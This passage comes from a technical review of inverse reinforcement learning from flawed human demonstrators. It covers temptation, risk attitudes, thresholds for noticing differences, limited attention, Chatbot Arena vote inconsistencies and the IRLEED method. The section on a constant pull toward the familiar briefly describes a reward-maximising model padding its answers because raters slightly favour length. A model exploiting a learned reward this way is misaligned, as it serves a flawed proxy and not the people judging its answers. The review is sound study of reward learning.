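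Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman compared these inferences with people's. They showed 120 people two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then one of the two routes. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people did not see the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. Their three leading explanations for each route matched the model's, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked ahead of temptation in both.

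The hardest test used three trips by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by the long route. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges also thought the person preferred it. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges' responses are consistent with an even split.

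Agreement with human judges shows that the model reasons about other people roughly as people do, but not that the model or the judges are right, because the walker was fictional and had no true preference to check. Evans and his co-authors call for better standards than human judgement. The evidence that ignoring the bias causes errors is stronger. The thesis *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* applied maximum entropy IRL to simulated demonstrators with several forms of inconsistent planning, and every form had a considerable effect on the learned reward.

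### Attitudes to risk

When outcomes are uncertain, people may distort the probabilities instead of the rewards. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, illustrate this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People offered 10 dollars for drawing red prefer the urn whose mixture they know, and they still prefer it when the 10 dollars is for drawing black. The prize is the same in both bets, so no f(r) can explain both choices.

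In the model that Singh and colleagues use, a person judges an uncertain cost Z by its worst average over a set Q of probability distributions:

ρ(Z) = max over q in Q of E_q[Z]

If Q contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral. The more pessimistic distributions Q contains, the more cautious the person is. The learner infers both Q and the weights in the cost function, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

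Ten volunteers in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car carried on as it was, sped up or braked, with a 30 per cent chance of each, or changed lanes, with a 10 per cent chance. The learner trained on one minute of driving and predicted the next. For all ten drivers, it predicted the gap between the cars better than a risk-neutral learner did, by 2.6 to 22 per cent. The improvement was small for drivers who were close to risk-neutral. One very cautious driver stayed about six car lengths back, and the model inferred that this driver treated braking as having a probability between 0.5 and 0.85.

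The study is valuable because the demonstrators were real, but nobody knew the drivers' true costs, so it measured only how well the learners predicted behaviour. For the cautious driver, both learners inferred nearly the same cost weights. For another driver, the risk-sensitive learner put 64 per cent of the weight on not falling too far behind, compared with 23 per cent for the risk-neutral learner. The choice of model can therefore greatly change the inferred reward, but the data can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Singh and colleagues also did not tell the drivers the probabilities, so some of the apparent caution may have come from a false belief about how often the leading car braked.

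Researchers can check the inferred reward directly in a simulation. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated users who compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. Some users weighed outcomes by their probabilities, while others followed prospect theory and feared rare collisions too much. For the users who followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed it chose much better actions than a simpler learner that assumed no bias, even though it had to estimate how strong their biases were. The simpler learner did better for the unbiased users, because the other learner's extra parameters gave it more ways to fit limited data incorrectly.

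A curve describing how people value gains can be applied to each reward or to the total return. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to the total. In the earlier example, the single 10 would then be worth ln 11 = 2.40 and the two 4s ln 9 = 2.20, so the demonstrator would choose correctly. They prove that an increasing curve applied to the total never changes the best plan when outcomes are certain. When outcomes are uncertain, it can make choices depend on past winnings, so that someone with 1,000 euros in hand takes a gamble they would refuse with nothing. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 laboratory members to choose actions in a small decision problem, and 10 of them let their choices depend on what they had already collected. An f(r) applied to each reward cannot reproduce this pattern. However, the study supplied the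 reward and inferred only the curve, and even then many curves could fit the same behaviour.

A model with the wrong curve may still fit the demonstrator's behaviour closely. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) simulated a demonstrator with a prospect-theory curve and fitted a model with an exponential curve to its behaviour. The fitted model still reproduced the demonstrator's most likely path through a grid. Its action probabilities differed from the demonstrator's by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.015 for a model with the correct curve.

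### People with several biases

The main objection to specifying a bias is that real people have many, some of them undiscovered, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulated demonstrators had one bias each, so their finding that specifying the right type of bias often suffices does not cover someone with a second bias unknown to the learner.

A learner can model several known biases at once, as in the doughnut example, but each added bias gives it another way to explain the same behaviour. Three trips were enough to suggest temptation, but noise, ignorance and taste could also explain them, so the learner could not determine what the person liked.

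Biases may also change with the task. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, used language models to classify people's explanations of their own risky choices. The reasons varied mainly with the problem's structure and less with the person. A person's f(r), measured on one set of gambles, might therefore fail on another. The review *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes a similar result from a large collection of gambles. Prospect theory and related models left much of the variation unexplained, even after researchers tuned them with neural networks. A model that mixed several theories according to the details of each gamble did better. Some of that pattern may come from the data, because *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found structured noise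 in the collection that was absent from a comparable laboratory study.

Prospect theory can still be useful, at least for prediction, because even a crude model of bias can improve on a model with none. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) found in user studies with robots that prospect theory predicted people's suboptimal choices better than models of rational or noisily rational people.

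The demonstrator may also not have the bias that the learner assumes. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied a perfectly rational planner with undistorted rewards that faces a point of no return, such as bankruptcy. In one example, a safe action always gains 1, while a risky one gains 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The optimal planner still plays safe in the 30 states closest to ruin, because a single loss there would ruin it. Far from ruin, a loss lowers its expected future return by about 2.23 times as much as a win raises it, close to the 2.25 that Kahneman and Tversky reported for people. Chen does not claim to explain human loss aversion. But a learner that left the risk of ruin out of its model could mistake this prudence for loss aversion and adjust the inferred reward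 for a distortion that does not exist.

The approach is therefore most convincing when one bias dominates, the designer has measured it in a similar task, and the model treats the remaining deviations as noise. The designer must also be confident that it is a bias and not a preference, since a passenger who hates losses might want a machine that avoids them just as strongly. Learning the bias from data would avoid specifying it in advance, but *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* found that the approximate planner this required lost more accuracy than the added flexibility gained.

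## Misjudging small differences in reward

An error can be too small for anyone to bother modelling and still decide what a demonstrator does. Suppose option A is better than option B by a true gap δ = r(A) − r(B). A demonstrator with reward deviations ε(A) and ε(B) compares r(A) + ε(A) with r(B) + ε(B), and so prefers B exactly when

ε(B) − ε(A) > δ

Deviations from the environment's reward can change how a demonstrator ranks two options only if the deviations differ between the options. Someone who overvalues both A and B by 0.5 still ranks them correctly, but someone who overvalues only B by 0.5 gets the order wrong whenever A is better by less than 0.5. In the three-option example, the gap was 0.2.

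The Boltzmann model also predicts that people confuse options with similar rewards. With β = 1 and no deviation, a demonstrator picks the better of two options 73 per cent of the time when the gap in reward is 1, 55 per cent when it is 0.2 and 50.5 per cent when it is 0.02. The share stays above a half however small the gap, so with enough data most choices will favour the better option. If the demonstrator overvalues the worse option by 0.5, the shares fall to 62, 43 and 38 per cent, so most choices favour the worse option at the two smaller gaps.

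A demonstrator who reverses a pair loses δ, the gap in the environment's reward between the two options. This is always less than the difference in deviations, so no single mistake loses much reward. Suppose the gaps between pairs range evenly from 0 to 2, and the demonstrator always overvalues the worse option by 0.5. A demonstrator without random error gets a quarter of the pairs wrong and loses an average of 0.25 on each of them. The losses become serious when the same mistake recurs throughout a long task.

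A fixed deviation is only one explanation for a misjudged difference. People may also be unable to perceive the difference, or they may not have looked closely enough, in which case it may not be small.

### Differences too small to notice

Economists generally assumed that someone indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, is also indifferent between X and Z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, with the sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but a person who likes one cube will prefer the first cup to the last.

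Luce called this pattern of preferences a semiorder. In its simplest form, the person prefers A to B if r(A) > r(B) + τ, where τ is their threshold for noticing a difference, and is indifferent if the rewards differ by τ or less. The threshold removes small differences, unlike the logarithmic curve of prospect theory, which only shrinks them.

A semiorder does not determine what people choose when they are indifferent, while the Boltzmann model gives even a terrible option some chance. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) combines the two. The person first discards every option that is noticeably worse than another, then chooses among the rest with Boltzmann-type probabilities. In the three-option example, a demonstrator with no deviation and a threshold of 0.5 would never take C, and would take A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. A Boltzmann learner would correctly infer A's lead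 over B, but no finite reward for C could account for C never being chosen. If the demonstrator instead tossed a coin between A and B, the learner would infer that they were equally good.

Comparisons with a third option can often reveal which of two options is better when they differ by less than the threshold. Suppose X, Y and Z are worth 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The person can't tell X from Y or Y from Z, but always prefers X to Z. X beats Z by more than the threshold and Y does not, so X is better than Y. Even a Boltzmann learner gets the order right if it sees equal numbers of all three comparisons, although it estimates the gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z as 0.76 instead of 0.4.

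Researchers testing reward learning often use simulated judges that ignore differences in reward below a threshold. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons of short clips, includes judges that call equally good clips equal, and others that skip poor pairs, focus on the end of a clip or make random mistakes. In *RIME* (2024), the judge answers "equal" whenever the total rewards of two clips differ by less than a threshold, and the learner counts that answer as half a vote for each clip. The half votes pull the two inferred rewards together, so the learner treats a gap below the threshold as zero unless other comparisons indicate otherwise.

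The threshold in such tests can be tiny. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) simulated people who judged how a robot arm should carry cups, blocks and utensils. These simulated judges called two situations equal if their values differed by at most 0.01, with each feature ranging from 0 to 1. This was the coarsest of three thresholds tried, chosen as the most realistic, and all three gave nearly identical results. The scoring left out near-equal pairs, but at least half of the test sets had none among their 1,000 pairs. The results are therefore little evidence about people who miss larger differences.

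People also differ from simulated judges in ways that a threshold may not capture. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports disagreements between people's choices and those of a scripted judge that always picks the clip with the higher total reward. On some easy tasks, existing methods learned better from the scripted judge than from people, so results with simulated judges can overstate how well a method learns from people.

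Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, let people say that two options are about equal. Their model adds the threshold to the Boltzmann formula:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ − δ))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ + δ))

P(about equal) = (exp(2τ) − 1)·P(A)·P(B)

When τ is zero, people never answer "about equal" and the ordinary formula returns. With τ = 1 and a true gap of 0.2, people choose A 31 per cent of the time and B 23 per cent, and call them about equal 46 per cent of the time. A learner that discards the "about equal" answers and applies the Boltzmann model to the rest will infer a gap of 0.29. If it counts them as half votes, it will infer 0.16. Both methods get the size of the gap wrong but still rank A above B.

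Bıyık and colleagues wanted to stop robots from asking questions that people can't answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. A common method, volume removal, picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most possibilities. It might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This splits the range in half, but nobody can answer it reliably. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between two identical options is an optimal question by this standard. Their alternative measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer and subtracts how uncertain the person would be, so it favours questions that are informative and easy to answer.

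The experiments tested both methods on 15 volunteers, who judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 who judged a real robot arm. Each volunteer answered 30 questions, half from each method in random order, and reported after each one whether they could tell the options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not distinguish, and the new method largely avoided them. The difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005). In both simulations, people also preferred the behaviour learned from the new method's easier questions. This is evidence that indistinguishable options impair learning, although the volunteers' true rewards were unknown.

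Larger differences in reward also make a fixed deviation less likely to change the answer, provided the deviation does not grow with them. Someone who overvalues one route by 0.5 will answer correctly once the gap exceeds 0.5. But someone who gives speed twice the weight it deserves may make the same mistake at every scale, because scaling up the differences between two options also scales up the error.

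### A constant pull toward the familiar

People may lean toward one kind of option whatever its merits. Let b(i) be the strength of this pull toward option i. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

β·δ + b(A) − b(B)

At β = 1, b is simply the reward deviation ε, which a Boltzmann learner mistakes for reward.

There is good evidence of such pulls in people's judgements of text written by language models. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that raters systematically favour familiar text. According to the news site The Decoder, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, and found that people favoured the answers that language models ranked as most likely. Zhang and colleagues write in a summary of their work that people prefer conventional text even to equally valid alternatives. When two answers are equally good, δ is zero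 and the slightest pull decides which one raters choose. A perfect learner would therefore still learn the raters' preference for familiar text.

Length has a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length influences human judgements, and that training a language model on those judgements can turn a slight skew toward longer answers into a large one. The reversal condition would predict this. A machine that maximises the inferred reward will pad its answers whenever the bonus for length exceeds the true penalty for padding, even if the bonus is too small to show in most human choices.

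A very small amount of data can bias a learned reward. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested this by removing examples containing lists from a training set, then adding comparisons that favoured lists. The original reward model preferred the answer with a list 51 per cent of the time. When the added comparisons made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 per cent. They probably had so much influence because the remaining data contained little other evidence about lists.

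A learner can also overestimate how strongly its raters prefer a feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated several superficial features of answers and compared the preferences of reward models with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. These features were unevenly distributed between the answers people had chosen and rejected in the training data, so the models could learn to rely on them.

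Removing a feature's influence on reward is risky because people sometimes have a good reason to favour that feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two methods for reducing the influence of length. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests for which people favoured the longer answer.

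### Differences that attention hides

A person who does not look closely can miss a difference of any size. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing models someone who compares two answers and finds it costly to gather information about them. Economists call this rational inattention. If each unit of information costs κ, the person's best strategy makes the log-odds, for any given state of the evidence, equal to a starting tendency plus the difference in payoff divided by κ. Xing uses this result to motivate a simpler model:

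log [P(A) / P(B)] = η + β·δ

Here δ is the difference the person would recognise after careful thought, and β measures how much attention they give it. The default η covers everything that favours one answer regardless of δ, including its format and the order of the answers. The equation resembles the Boltzmann model with a constant added, but β and η can change from one pair to the next.

Two comparisons can therefore produce the same vote split for different reasons. If the true gap is 0.2 and β is 1, the log-odds are 0.2 and A gets 55 per cent of the votes. If the gap is 4 and β is 0.05, A still gets 55 per cent. A Boltzmann learner that assumes β = 1 will infer a gap of 0.2 in both cases. Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" when the answers have similar value, and "hard because hidden" when a large difference is difficult to detect. For example, a fluent answer may contain a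 serious error that few readers notice.

Weak attention also lets a smaller constant pull reverse the majority's preference, because the majority prefers the worse option whenever the pull toward it exceeds β·δ. With β = 0.05, a pull of 0.25 is enough to overturn a gap of 4, so a large gap protects against small deviations only if people notice it.

Even when there is no pull, weak attention greatly increases the amount of data a learner needs. Xing considers a learner that knows β and the size of the gap, and only has to determine which option is better. To keep the probability of a mistake at or below α, it needs at least

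n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

independent choices. For a gap of 0.2, β = 1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the minimum is 81. If β falls to 0.1, it rises to 8,100, and if β is zero, no number of choices is enough. A learner that seeks out evenly split pairs, on the theory that they are the most informative, could waste its questions on pairs that nobody has examined properly.

More votes cannot separate reward, attention and default either. Xing proves that any set of rewards and attention levels can reproduce the observed votes if each pair's default is set to whatever remains of its log-odds after subtracting β·δ. Even without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority in every pair will fit the votes if attention can vary freely. A learner needs restrictions on what can vary, or another kind of evidence, such as response times or answers to questions about neglected features.

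### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can leave detectable inconsistencies in the votes. If a single set of rewards explains the votes, the log-odds must add up along any chain. For example, if A leads B by 0.1 and B leads C by 0.5, A must lead C by 0.6. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A then sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Xing proves that rewards can reproduce all the log-odds exactly if and only if every such loop sums to zero.

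Uneven attention usually breaks this rule. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. With a small overall level of attention, the votes might look like this:

| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Votes for the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |

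The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but people notice B's advantage over C far more easily than A's advantage over C. The reward differences implied by their choices, going from A to B to C and back to A, sum to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. They would have to sum to zero for any set of rewards to fit all three pairs, so none can.

A Boltzmann learner finds the closest fit it can. If it sees the three pairs equally often, it chooses rewards that predict the right total number of wins for each option. With C's reward set to zero, and x and y standing for the rewards of A and B, this requirement is approximately

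2x − y = 0.2

2y − x = 0.4

The solution is x = 0.27 and y = 0.33, which puts B above A because B's clear win over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to A. A wins 52.5 per cent of its comparisons, while B wins 47.5 per cent against A and 62.2 per cent against C, an average of 54.9 per cent.

The reversal can occur even when the votes are not close. Xing found that it persists when the log-odds are four times as large, when B beats C with 88 per cent of the votes. But it depends on how many comparisons of each pair the learner collects. If the learner in the example had three times as many comparisons of A against B as of either other pair, it would rank A first.

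However, a constant pull passes the loop test, because if each option has its own fixed b(i), the pulls cancel around the loop just as the rewards do. Equally weak attention to every pair also passes, since it only rescales the rewards. Passing the test therefore does not show that the inferred reward is right, although a failure does show that something other than a single set of rewards influenced the votes.

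### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31 per cent, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Random variation creates some inconsistency even when a single set of rewards is correct, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated votes from it 2,000 times. Inconsistent loops accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the real log-odds (measured by weighted squares) and an average of 2.5 per cent in the simulations. Only 0.8 per cent of the simulations reached the real figure. The result held when pairs needed at least 50 or at least 200 votes to be included, but counting ties as half wins weakened it to p = 0.06.

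This is reasonable evidence that no single set of rewards explains the votes exactly. But the departure is small, and inattention may not be the cause. Xing combined votes from many people and many kinds of request, and differences between them can create inconsistent loops even if everyone pays close attention. The website's choice of which models to compare may also have contributed. The excess of loops was largest for coding requests, as one might expect if code takes more attention to judge, but there was too little data to be confident of this (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics, which fits inattention only if people find mathematical answers easier to check.

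A laboratory experiment shows more clearly how people handle small differences. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) showed 25 people two tilted bars and asked which was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew which bar was closer and by how much. Apart from ties, this difference had three levels. Xing analysed the 31,854 choices and found that they followed the Boltzmann curve, with the log-odds of a correct choice rising by 1.14 per level. At the smallest difference, that means people chose correctly about 76 per cent of the time. The rise per level varied between people from 0.45 to 2.70, which is equivalent to 61 to 94 per cent correct at the smallest difference.

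People were therefore more often right than wrong about small differences, as the Boltzmann model predicts. But they had little reason to favour one tilted bar over another, so the experiment could easily miss the kind of bias that appears when people judge familiar objects or writing.

The experiment also recorded response times, which fell from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while its response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still little, but a learner could combine many response times to distinguish near ties from clear differences. Response times might not help with a hidden flaw, because a reader who never suspects a problem has no reason to slow down.

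People were also more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer. For a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one level of real difference. Looking longer may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already inclined to choose.

### From comparisons to demonstrated actions

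These results concern comparisons, in which a person picks one of two options. Much of the theory also applies to demonstrated actions if δ is the difference in value between two actions in the same state, including the value of what follows each action. The reversal condition stays the same. A constant pull toward an action still looks like reward, at least in a single decision, and the effects of attention and defaults can still be mistaken for a difference in value. The minimum number of choices applies when a demonstrator faces the same two actions repeatedly.

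The loop test is harder to apply to a driver who chooses among three roads at once, because some set of rewards will exactly fit any three nonzero shares of the driver's choices. To run the test, a researcher would have to see how the driver chooses between each pair of roads, perhaps when roadworks close the third. The example in which correct majorities produce a wrong ranking also does not apply when all three roads are always open, because the learner then gives the highest reward to the road the driver takes most often.

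Attention may also work differently in demonstrations, because people decide what to consider before they plan a course of action. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models a driver who selects some of the objects on the road and then plans perfectly as if the others did not exist. The driver is more likely to include an object if considering it improves the plan, but each included object adds a mental effort penalty of 1, and a personal bias can make some kinds of object easier to ignore. The penalty is 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car.

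The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases, recorded 125 trips by each, and tried to recover the biases from the trips. They could estimate a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because parked cars matter so much to a good plan that their value tends to outweigh the driver's bias. In this model, people mostly overlook things of little consequence, whereas in Xing's model they can miss large differences. Because the drivers were simulated, the results can't show which kind of oversight is more common among real drivers.

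Small errors are especially costly in demonstrations because they can repeat. Suppose every step offers the same two actions, worth 1.0 and 0.9, and the choice does not affect later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, someone who always takes the worse action loses

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

This is 100 times the loss from a single step. How much the error harms a machine that learns from the demonstrator depends on the source of the error. The table is for a Boltzmann learner with unlimited data, with β = 1 for the Boltzmann demonstrators.

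| Demonstrator | Takes the worse action | Demonstrator's average loss | Machine's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 47.5% | 4.75 | 0 |
| Can't notice a gap of 0.1 and tosses a coin | 50% | 5 | 0 to 10, depending on how it breaks ties |
| Random error and a pull of 0.2 toward the worse action | 52.5% | 5.25 | 10 |

The demonstrators perform almost equally badly, but the machine learns to make the best choice every time from one and the worst choice every time from another. Telling these two apart takes a long record. By Xing's formula, a learner needs at least 324 choices to distinguish log-odds of 0.1 from log-odds of −0.1 with a 5 per cent chance of error.

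People who can't notice a small difference at each step may notice the total. A driver might not realise that one lane costs six seconds at each of 100 junctions, but will probably notice arriving ten minutes late. Judging whole journeys can therefore overcome a threshold, but not a constant pull, because the pull also accumulates. Over 100 steps, a pull of 0.2 per step adds up to 20, twice the total advantage of the better action.

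## One shared reward and a personal deviation for each demonstrator

A constant pull looks like reward however long a learner watches one person. Watching several people may help, because they need not all lean the same way. Suppose a taxi firm records three drivers who all want to get their passengers home quickly. One is fond of the river road, another hates paying tolls and the third avoids left turns. A learner could attribute what the drivers have in common to the environment's reward and treat the rest as personal. Driver i's internal reward is then

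r_i = r + ε_i

where r is the environment reward and ε_i is that driver's own deviation. The designer doesn't have to specify the deviations in advance, as a model of loss aversion or temptation would require.

### Pooling the demonstrations

The simplest way to use several demonstrators is to put all their trips into one dataset and run ordinary IRL on it. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the resulting policy performs exactly as well as the average demonstrator. This is because maximum entropy IRL matches the average feature totals in the data, and equal totals mean equal returns. If three drivers contribute the same number of trips and have average returns of 10, 8 and 3, the pooled policy has an average return of 7.

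This applies to a machine that copies the fitted choice probabilities. A machine that maximises the inferred reward avoids the drivers' random mistakes, so if the drivers differ only in β, it always picks the better of two roads.

Personal deviations can lead a learner to rank the worse option first. Suppose road A's true reward is 0.2 higher than road B's. Two drivers undervalue A by 0.4 and a third overvalues it by 0.8, so the internal reward for A minus that for B is −0.2 for each of the first two drivers and 1.0 for the third. If all three choose with β = 10, the first two take B 88 per cent of the time and the third almost always takes A. B then gets 59 per cent of the pooled choices, so a learner using the pooled record ranks B first, even though the average internal difference is 0.2 in A's favour, the same as the true difference.

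Pooling does little harm when the same drivers choose less precisely. At β = 1, their combined choices imply that A leads by 0.18. Precise drivers nearly always take their favourite road, so their pooled choices show how many drivers prefer each road but little about how strongly they prefer it. A learner that estimates each driver's internal reward separately can also use the strength of each preference, but it may need a lot of data. At β = 10, the third driver takes B only about once in 22,000 choices, so a learner with a short record can't distinguish a lead of 1.0 from a much larger one.

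### Estimating each demonstrator's deviation

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, gives every demonstrator a deviation and a rationality coefficient. It writes driver i's internal reward as (θ + ε_i)·f, where f lists the features, θ holds the shared weights and ε_i holds that driver's adjustments to them. The driver follows the Boltzmann model with rationality coefficient β_i. The learner looks for the values that make all the recorded trips most likely:

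L(θ, ε, β) = Σᵢ Σ_τ log P(τ | θ, ε_i, β_i)

The inner sum covers the trips τ by driver i.

As with a single demonstrator, the choices depend only on the product of precision and reward weights, here u_i = β_i·(θ + ε_i). Let g_i be the driver's average feature totals minus those the model predicts. In maximum entropy IRL, g_i is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to u_i, meaning the direction in which a small change improves the fit fastest. The chain rule then gives the gradients for the three unknowns:

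- for the shared weights θ: Σᵢ β_i·g_i
- for driver i's deviation ε_i: β_i·g_i
- for driver i's precision β_i: (θ + ε_i)·g_i

Suppose one driver uses fewer toll roads than the model predicts. The update lowers the weight on tolls in both that driver's ε_i and the shared θ. If another driver uses more toll roads than predicted, the two effects on θ partly cancel. More precise drivers, who have a higher β_i, influence θ more because the update multiplies each driver's difference between actual and predicted behavior by β_i before summing. The learner raises β_i when the driver's actual trips have higher reward than the predicted ones, under that driver's estimated reward, since the driver must be choosing high-reward trips more consistently than the model assumed.

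IRLEED alternates between computing each driver's policy from the current estimates and using the gradients to improve those estimates. In their simplest experiment, Beliaev and Pedarsani updated θ until it converged before updating ε and β, and ran this cycle twice.

The likelihood alone allows the learner to set θ to zero and explain each driver entirely by ε_i. To prevent this, the neural-network version of Beliaev and Pedarsani's method penalizes the squared size of the deviations, which amounts to assuming that each person's reward differs only slightly from the shared one.

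The penalty also keeps the learner from reading too much into a few choices. Suppose a driver's n trips suggest a weight that differs from the shared one by d. The learner chooses the personal deviation ε that minimises n·(d − ε)² + k·ε², where k is the strength of the penalty. The solution is ε = d·n/(n + k). With k = 10, the learner accepts a third of the apparent difference after 5 trips and 91 per cent of it after 100. Statisticians call this arrangement a mixed-effects model. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses it to learn people's tastes in generated images, and recommends it for users who have compared only a few pairs.

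### How well IRLEED performs

The most direct test used a gridworld, a simulated board on which every square had its own reward weight. Beliaev and Pedarsani created five demonstrators at a time, drew their deviations from a normal distribution with mean zero, and recorded 40 trips by each. They tried 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, repeating each 100 times at random. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3 per cent more reward on average than those of ordinary IRL. The advantage grew with the size of the deviations, especially when the demonstrators chose precisely, as expected from the example of the two roads.

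Beliaev and Pedarsani also mapped the rewards that ordinary IRL and IRLEED inferred in one of these settings. The demonstrators had visited one corner too often, and ordinary IRL overestimated that corner's reward. IRLEED removed most of this visible bias. The map is encouraging, but it covers only one setting, and the demonstrators' deviations had a mean of zero, which favors IRLEED because it relies on deviations canceling out.

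The other experiments measured only how well the machine performed. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, three simulated demonstrators chose actions using trained action values. The researchers added random choice, a fixed distortion of the values, or both. The table compares IRLEED with IQ, the IRL method it builds on. Both methods could practise in the simulator. A score of 1 equals the performance of the best demonstrator in that row.

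| Demonstrators | Average demonstrator | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice and distorted values | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Random choice only | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Distorted values only | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| Neither | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator whenever the data were flawed, and did not reduce performance when they were clean. But the best demonstrator scored only 171 points in the top row, compared with 277 in the bottom row. A score of 1.28 in the top row is therefore about 219 points, which is less than a good demonstrator scores.

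The Atari experiments mixed games played by a trained program with games played by skilled people. In Space Invaders, adding the human games raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 but left IQ's at about 755. In Qbert, IRLEED rose from 8,049 to 9,336 and IQ from 8,092 to 8,182. These gains probably have little to do with mistaken rewards. The people outscored the program in both games, but their recordings came from web browsers and had different colours and frame rates. IRLEED's personal terms may have accounted for these differences.

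In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to move forward, the demonstrations came from policies with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED did better than IQ when both learned from the mixture, but worse than either method did when it learned from the best policy alone. The personal term adjusted the demonstrator's actions directly in Hopper, and adjusted action values in the Lunar Lander and Atari tests. None of these three tests shows that IRLEED recovers the environment's reward.

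### Shared errors stay in the shared reward

IRLEED can't guarantee that recovery, because many values of θ fit the demonstrations equally well. Adding 3 to one of the shared weights and subtracting 3 from the same weight in every driver's ε_i changes neither θ + ε_i nor the predicted choices for any driver. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true θ is only one of the values that maximise the likelihood. The gradient for θ is the sum of the gradients for the deviations, so once each ε_i fits its own driver, the gradient for θ is zero whatever the value of θ.

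The penalty then determines which θ the learner returns. Suppose the drivers are equally precise, and the learner knows their precision and has a long enough record to know each driver's internal weight w_i on some feature. The deviations are w_i − θ, so the learner minimises Σᵢ (w_i − θ)². This sum is smallest when θ is the average of the w_i, which makes the shared reward the average of the drivers' internal rewards.

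In the table, the environment's true weight on the feature is 1.0.

| What the drivers get wrong | Internal weights | Shared weight | Estimated deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal deviations of +0.6, −0.2 and −0.1 | 1.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.5, −0.3, −0.2 |
| A deviation of +0.5 common to all | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Both | 2.1, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.5, −0.3, −0.2 |

The personal quirks mostly cancel, leaving an error of 0.1. The common deviation does not cancel, and the learner estimates every driver's deviation as zero. When the drivers have both kinds, the estimated deviations are the same as for the quirks alone, so they don't reveal the error caused by the common deviation.

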